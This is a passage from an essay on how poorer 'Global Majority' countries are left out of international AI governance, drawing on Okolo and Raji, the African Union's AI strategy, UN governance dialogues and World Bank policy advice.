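In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that most of the world has little say in the rules for AI. They define the Global Majority as countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They say the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are gaining influence without most of these countries being involved. A country may copy European law because its companies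 want to sell to Europe, but lack the officials to enforce it.

Okolo and Raji argue that exclusion from rule-making begins long before a summit. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. China and the United States together hold about 84% of AI patents, and many trained researchers leave poorer countries for better-paid jobs elsewhere. The countries and companies that build the technology then set its standards, which helps them stay ahead. The category of a Global Majority is rather broad for this argument. Okolo and Raji treat China as an exception and note that India is building serious AI capabilities, so the problem is much worse for some members than for others.

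Poorer countries have also begun to write their own rules. In July 2024 the African Union, which has 55 members, released a continental AI strategy. The EU's law sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are, from minimal to unacceptable risk. The African strategy sorts risks by the kind of harm:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and the use of water by data centres
- risks from the systems themselves, such as bias and misuse of data
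- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, including the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity

Okolo and Raji see this as a response to African experience, including pollution from mining and oil. The strategy is not binding. Nigeria and Kenya have had AI bills before their parliaments, but Okolo and Raji find that one of the Nigerian bills does not include risk levels or detailed technical requirements.

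The UN has tried to widen participation in AI governance. At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, its training institute and the ITU briefed more than 50 ambassadors on AI governance and diplomacy, according to UNITAR's *AI for Good* (2025). The subject is close to Bjola's usual work on diplomacy. A year later the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired it, told the ITU that only the UN had the reach to bring the many separate discussions together.

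Wider attendance may not produce agreement. Washington, Brussels and Beijing are pursuing competing approaches, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). The UN's scientific panel warned that evidence may come too late for policymakers to act on it. Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) called the July forum genuinely inclusive but said it had left industry and citizens "outside the room". This may matter less for industry, since large firms have other ways to reach officials that citizens of poor countries usually lack.

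The World Bank's report identifies conditions that countries can work on without waiting for a treaty. The Bank recommends that they first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local needs, and only later try to build advanced models. All of this requires electricity, internet access, education and capable institutions. Adapting AI also requires computing power, skilled workers and data in local languages. The World Bank cites an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries.

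On regulation, the Bank advises governments to start with voluntary industry standards, including independent audits and impact assessments. Where these fail to protect people, it says governments should apply existing laws and develop flexible new ones. It gives this advice because many poorer countries have few regulators and the technology is changing quickly. But if Okolo and Raji are right that the leading companies already set the standards in practice, poorer countries that follow this advice will begin with rules that those companies helped to write. The Bank recognises that market forces may not be enough and recommends international cooperation to give developing countries more leverage. Many of the poorest countries have yet to decide what they would use that leverage for. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of the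 25 low-income countries to have done so.
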